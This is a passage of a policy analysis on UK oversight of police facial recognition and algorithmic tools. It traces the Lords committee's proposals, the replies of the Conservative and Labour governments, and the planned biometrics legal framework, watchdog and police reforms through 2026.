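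Much of the database's value comes from sparing officers from repeating work. When the police seize a computer, software can compare its files with images already in the database. The Home Office expected a newer version of this tool to process a one-terabyte drive in 30 minutes instead of up to 24 hours. A second tool sorts images by severity before an officer checks them. The department expected this to raise the number graded per hour from 200 to as many as 2,000. A third matches scenes across images to help identify the children. The Home Office had also told the committee that facial recognition software was searching the database for links between cases, and that trained officers reviewed every potential match.

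Sanderson had worked on child sexual abuse at the Home Office when it introduced the database, and she already considered it "game-changing". A case with 10,000 images, which might once have taken three days to review, could take an hour. Investigators caught offenders sooner, had more time to identify victims and saw less of the material themselves. But the implication that the committee had failed to appreciate such tools annoyed her.

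Sanderson also said that it "would be misleading" to suggest that the database was typical of how police forces acquired technology. The Home Office had helped to develop it with the police and industry, piloted it and then introduced it in every force, and had spent £18.2 million on the programme by 2019. Most of the tools that worried the committee had instead been bought by individual forces from private companies, often without independent evidence that they worked.

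She was right, and the example arguably helps the committee more than the government, because it shows a national organisation developing and testing a tool before all the forces use it. The government could have replied that it managed this without a new Act or a certification body, although Sharpe did not mention the database. But it would then have had to explain why it did not do the same for other tools.

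### Sharpe's evidence that the technology works

Sharpe did address whether the technology worked, saying "The answer is yes" and citing facial recognition as evidence. He said that all forces used it to search stored images, and he repeated figures the Home Office had given the committee a year earlier, chiefly about 100 identifications a month in South Wales and about 70 arrests during live trials.

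The government had also used the monthly figure in 2021, when it answered a different parliamentary committee, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium*. Sharpe's figures are good evidence that facial recognition can find people the police are looking for. They do not show how many people the live cameras scanned, how many false alerts the software produced, or how many of the 70 suspects the police would have caught anyway. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the arrests justified the intrusion or whether the same officers would have achieved more on other work.

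The figures also don't cover software that predicts crime, which several speakers found more worrying. Hamwee described how it can mislead the police. If a force sends more officers to an estate, they detect more crime there, the recorded crime rate rises, and the program's predictions lead the force to send officers back.

On bias, Sharpe relied on the same American testing as Malthouse, which had found almost no bias in the algorithm that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police used. Clement-Jones and others claimed in the debate that facial recognition misidentifies women and people from ethnic minorities more often. The testing is a strong reply because it examined the product in use, while their evidence was about facial recognition software in general. But Paddick had described another kind of discrimination that no accuracy test would reveal. If the police use AI to predict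 street crime in poor neighbourhoods but not to investigate high-value fraud, the burden falls on the people who live in those neighbourhoods, however accurate the software is.

Sharpe closed by saying that there was broad consensus on the need for a long-term approach, but that he did not know whether this would stop members being disheartened. Hamwee replied that a commitment to the spirit of the report "gets us only so far" and that the government seemed to agree "with our diagnosis, but not what we propose as the cure". This overstated how far Sharpe agreed with the diagnosis. He had accepted that oversight bodies overlapped, that officers needed to understand their tools and that the police should be open about using them. But the committee had also found that the law did not control these tools well enough, and he had just told its members that the existing regulatory model was "proportionate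 and mature".

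## Where the two sides part, and what later events show

After the November 2022 debate, ministers and the committee still disagreed about whether existing law was enough, whether to make transparency compulsory, whether the police needed a national regulator, and whether local elected officials could oversee the technology. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, so a later change of policy does not necessarily mean anyone changed their mind. Lord Ponsonby, who spoke for Labour in the debate, had already agreed with all the committee's recommendations.

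### Existing law

The committee followed up in late 2023 with a short investigation of live facial recognition. Baroness Hamwee sent its conclusions to James Cleverly, then home secretary, in a letter dated 26 January 2024 (Hamwee, 2024). According to Computer Weekly's *Government dismisses Lords' concerns over facial recognition*, the committee accepted that the technology was valuable to the police, but found no clear legal basis for using it and no rigorous standards to control it. It asked for legislation on facial recognition, national regulations on how forces decide whether scanning a crowd is lawful, and regular research into public attitudes. It did not want ministers to wait for another court case. This request was narrower than the one in 2022, which covered every kind of algorithmic tool.

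The committee was particularly worried about watchlists. Forces were using live facial recognition to look for people wanted for shoplifting and traffic offences, although senior officers had said they kept it for the most serious crimes. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, told the committee in December 2023 that her force compiled its watchlists by type of crime, not person by person, and that an officer of at least superintendent rank approved them. Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, objected that the police should have to justify each name on its own facts. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal had criticised loose rules about watchlists, among other faults. A rule that admits everyone wanted for a given offence is tighter, but it can still produce a very long list.

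The government published its reply on 8 April 2024. By Computer Weekly's count, it claimed six times that a "comprehensive legal framework" already existed. The government said that national guidance now dealt with the problems in the Bridges case, and that independent testing of the algorithms meant forces were meeting their equality duty. It saw nothing wrong with looking for minor offenders alongside serious ones, and cited the High Court's view that there could be considerable benefit in including everyone wanted on a warrant. This is reasonable, because once the cameras are scanning a crowd, adding a name to the list does not mean scanning more people. However, the serious offenders are the main justification for scanning the crowd, and that justification is much weaker if most of the people on the list are minor offenders.

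The government also rejected the complaint that the police had scanned hundreds of thousands of faces for relatively few arrests, saying that the cameras deter and disrupt crime as well. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives some evidence for this from Croydon in south London, where the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. The cameras led to 173 arrests, and the force reported 10.5 per cent less crime in the area than in the previous year. Without a similar area for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the fall the cameras caused. The results are also little help in judging whether the law is adequate.

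Labour did not open a consultation on a new law until 4 December 2025. The ministerial statement launching it, UK Parliament's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), said the government wanted to support the use of facial recognition "with a clearer legal framework". The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) had promised a response within 12 weeks, but the response came on 4 November 2026, about six months late.

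In that response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it would introduce a statutory framework for biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies, with specific powers and obligations for the bodies that use them. It had concluded that the public supported specific legislation. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the government based this conclusion partly on research with a representative sample of 3,920 adults, because it did not regard the 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails as representative.

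The Home Office later described the existing legal requirements as "a vast patchwork system" in need of clear and consistent laws. Malthouse had called much the same laws a "web of legislation" in 2022. The government did not concede that the police had acted unlawfully, so its decision does not confirm the committee's claim that there was no clear legal basis. But the decision is hard to reconcile with Lord Sharpe's view that the existing model was "proportionate and mature".

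Some evidence also suggests that the College of Policing's national guidance had not produced consistent practice. Four years after it was issued, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, reported that recent deployments he had watched differed from force to force (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was still urging the police to improve how they governed facial recognition data (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). This shows that the regulator was doing its job under existing law, but also that the police had not got everything right. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) welcomed the promise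 of more clarity but said that data protection law had to remain central under any new statute.

The new law will require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and led by intelligence, with officers using it only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. This addresses another fault identified in the Bridges case, the lack of limits on where a force could deploy the cameras. But the threshold is low, because wanted people could nearly always be in the middle of a large city on a Saturday. Much will therefore depend on the detailed rules on proportionality.

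The government intends to make these changes through the Police Reform Bill, which it announced in May 2026 in the King's Speech, the list of planned laws that the monarch reads out in Parliament. Ministers had still not introduced the bill on 17 November, when Webster said he looked forward to seeing it. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the bill would also create a national police service and merge some of the 43 forces. The mergers have met fierce opposition, and the journalist Danny Shaw saw no prospect yet of the legislation they would need (Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*). The facial recognition rules are much less contentious, but the dispute over mergers may delay them because they are in the same bill.

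The committee should not be credited with the change of policy, because many others had also asked for a law. They included a former biometrics commissioner, the Ryder Review and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The campaign group Big Brother Watch claimed in *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King's Speech* (2026) that ministers had "finally agreed to our longstanding demand". The Home Office said its measures followed the public consultation.

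The new framework is also much narrower than the Act the committee proposed in 2022. A program that predicts reoffending from criminal records does not need to recognise faces or fingerprints, so it would probably fall outside rules on biometrics and similar technologies. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the law to cover any tool the police use to classify, monitor, profile or draw inferences about people, whatever technology it uses. Webster welcomed a commitment to bring unforeseen technologies under the new oversight system and thought it essential that Parliament be able to add them later.

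For other algorithmic tools, Labour ministers have so far given much the same answer as the Conservatives. Lord Katz, a government whip, told the Lords in January 2026 that police tools had to comply with the Equality Act and data protection law, and that forces should withdraw any that could not (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). He said forces should not use an inherently opaque system without rigorous testing and strong human review. When Lord Clement-Jones asked what training officers had in the law on automated decisions, Katz said he would have to reply in writing.

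### Compulsory transparency

In February 2024 the government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for central government bodies, but not for councils or police forces. It did this through policy, without an Act of Parliament. In January the committee had written to ask that the standard include police facial recognition algorithms. The government replied in April only that the Home Office would work with other departments to assess the best approach.

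The government's earlier objections became less convincing once ministers made openness compulsory for their own departments. Sharpe had warned in 2022 that a legal duty could turn openness into a "tick-box exercise". If compulsion has that effect, it is not obvious why ministers thought it suitable for departments. They could answer that a policy is easier to change than a statute, and that they can direct departments in a way they cannot direct chief constables.

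On 22 January 2026 the Lords considered a Liberal Democrat amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made police forces disclose all their algorithmic tools through the standard. Katz agreed that transparency was important but opposed it. He said the government had designed the standard for departments and their agencies, not for operationally independent police forces. He added that its entries were highly technical, with little narrative, and so "would risk burying key information in jargon". He also thought that disclosing every tool, beyond what the standard's exemptions allowed, could reveal police tactics.

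The last of these arguments is the best. If a force has to reveal how it detects organised fraud, for example, the fraudsters may learn how to avoid detection. But this supports exemptions, which the standard already has, and the Lords could have amended the proposal to keep them. The complaint about jargon is a reason to improve the form police fill in, but it does not explain why filling it in should be voluntary. Katz said that the government had commissioned work on transparency measures for police AI and was developing policies with police chiefs to encourage openness. He also said that all forces in England and Wales had signed a covenant on the use of AI. These steps may well lead to more disclosure, though forces will apparently still be free to disclose nothing.

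Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Conservative who supported police use of AI, then asked Katz what the police were using it for. He said that each force decided for itself which tools to test or deploy, gave a general answer, and promised to write to her. His letter of 4 February, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), took its examples from the government's recent white paper on police reform. Some forces were transcribing interviews automatically, and one transcription tool had saved an estimated 33,000 hours of investigators' time. Others were trying out software to classify crime reports or to remove sensitive details from video. Katz did not name the forces or the products. Baroness Sanderson had told Malthouse in January 2022 that nobody really knew who was using what. The minister still had to rely on a policy document to answer a friendly question about it, and a public register would have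 given Neville-Rolfe a much better answer.

The King's Speech did include a different kind of transparency law, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. According to the law firm Capsticks' *37 bills announced in the King's Speech*, the bill would require public authorities and officials to act with candour, including in inquiries and investigations. This is close to the duty of candour the committee had asked ministers to consider. If something had gone badly wrong, it could help a family find out what a police algorithm did, but it is unlikely to tell the public where forces are using such algorithms now.

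### A national regulator

In 2022 the government was "not persuaded" that the police needed a national body. It now plans to create an independent watchdog that will combine and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. Its powers would overlap with those the committee wanted, but the two bodies would differ greatly.

| | The committee's national body | The watchdog announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
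| Standards | Sets minimum scientific standards, which ministers turn into regulations | Advises on standards; the government consults it on a legal code of practice |
| Certification | Approves each tool before a force may use it | No announced power to approve tools, although independent tests for bias will be compulsory |
| Audit | Audits how forces use their tools | Monitors compliance, with details of its audit powers still to come |
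| Stopping use | Refuses to certify new tools in circumstances that justify a moratorium | Can seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules |
| Tools covered | All advanced technologies in policing and justice | Biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies |

The committee wanted a regulator that could stop police from using a bad product. The watchdog would usually use its strongest power, an injunction, after a force had broken the rules, and the Home Office expects it to do so only "in extreme cases". An injunction would also apply to a particular force, unlike a moratorium, which would halt a technology everywhere. If a new kind of software proved unreliable but every force using it had followed the code, the powers announced so far would let the watchdog recommend that ministers act. It is not clear that they would let it stop anyone from using the software.

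The watchdog might, however, be more useful than a certification body in controlling how police use software, which was the source of most of the problems in South Wales. The committee would have left decisions about each deployment to the police, whereas a regulator that can take a force to court for breaking a code on watchlists could deal with such problems directly. The government has also accepted the case for testing products centrally, at least for facial recognition. The Home Office has had a new algorithm for searching stored images independently tested, and will make it available to all forces from 2027. This is close to the committee's proposal for central evaluation and local buying, although no force has to wait for a certificate.

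Webster was pleased that the watchdog would have compliance powers, and thought a single body should help to clarify a "cluttered regulatory landscape". But he said the plans lacked important detail about who would judge whether a particular technology worked and was acceptable, how national standards would emerge, which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The committee's scheme answered most of these questions. Webster also called for clear coordination with other regulators, since just adding another body to the existing 30 would make the confusion worse.

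The watchdog is separate from Police.AI, the new national centre for AI in policing, which exists to help forces use the technology. Katz described a £115 million programme that would focus on time-consuming administrative work, such as reviewing CCTV footage and preparing case files, and ensure that forces tested tools rigorously before using them. That testing could meet part of the need for certification, and it covers software that the facial recognition law will not. But Katz did not say the centre could stop a force from buying a product that failed, and an organisation whose job is to spread AI through the police is not well placed to regulate it. The centre's role looks more like an expanded version of the scientific advice Sharpe offered in 2022.

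Ministers have also gone further than the committee on purchasing. They want the planned National Police Service to buy technology centrally, to save money and introduce new tools faster, whereas the committee had been content to let each force choose from a list of certified products. A single national buyer can demand much better evidence from sellers than a small force could, but a bad choice will affect the whole country. When the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026, it cited the abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)). That precedent gives some support to Malthouse's preference for letting forces experiment locally. The MPs are also asking what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence.

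### Local elected oversight

The Conservative government answered several of the committee's proposals by saying that police and crime commissioners already held forces to account. Labour now plans to abolish the commissioners in 2028 and pass their powers to regional mayors or, elsewhere, to policing and crime boards made up of local council leaders, according to the Teesdale Mercury's *Claims county will lose out if police reforms go ahead* (2026). The Labour government said the role had not worked, because few people knew who their commissioner was and there was little sign that it had improved confidence in the police. Abolition will depend on the Police Reform Bill.

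This supports Lord Hunt, who doubted in 2022 that commissioners had the authority to oversee fast-moving technology. But the government did not say that commissioners had failed to scrutinise algorithms, and it has not given up on elected oversight, since mayors and council leaders are elected too. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, told MPs in September 2026 that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, favoured "devolution by default" and had direct experience of overseeing the police as mayor of Greater Manchester (Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). The government has therefore kept Malthouse's principle that local politicians should hold the police to account, but not the commissioners he was relying on to do it.

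People are more likely to have heard of their mayor than of their commissioner, which should help, but mayors will not necessarily be better at assessing software. Burnham was already the mayor in charge of police oversight in Greater Manchester when its force introduced iOPS in 2019, the troubled computer system that Malthouse had mentioned to the committee. A board of council leaders may find the job even harder, because its members will also have councils to run. Neither arrangement supplies the specialist knowledge that Hunt thought was missing.

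The other reforms may also move decisions about technology further from local control. On 18 November 2026 Mahmood announced about 200 Local Police Commands, each with a named commander who would answer to the local community and elected officials (Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026)). These commands will deal with everyday crime such as burglary and phone theft. Specialist services will sit above them, and the National Police Service will sit above those. It will be responsible for ensuring that the police have the technology they need. A local commander will be able to explain to residents why officers used a face-matching program on their high street, but may have had no say in choosing the program.

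Some of this is still unsettled. Shaw reported that 29 commissioners and two deputy mayors had asked Burnham to stop the mergers, arguing that there was no evidence that larger forces perform better. Shaw also reported that people who knew the prime minister thought he was lukewarm about the mergers. Mansfield (2026) explained in *Could UK policing reforms provide a roadmap to devolved policing in Wales?* that the government will have to design a separate system to replace commissioners in Wales. So it is not yet clear which elected officials will oversee South Wales Police, the force whose cameras led to the Bridges case.
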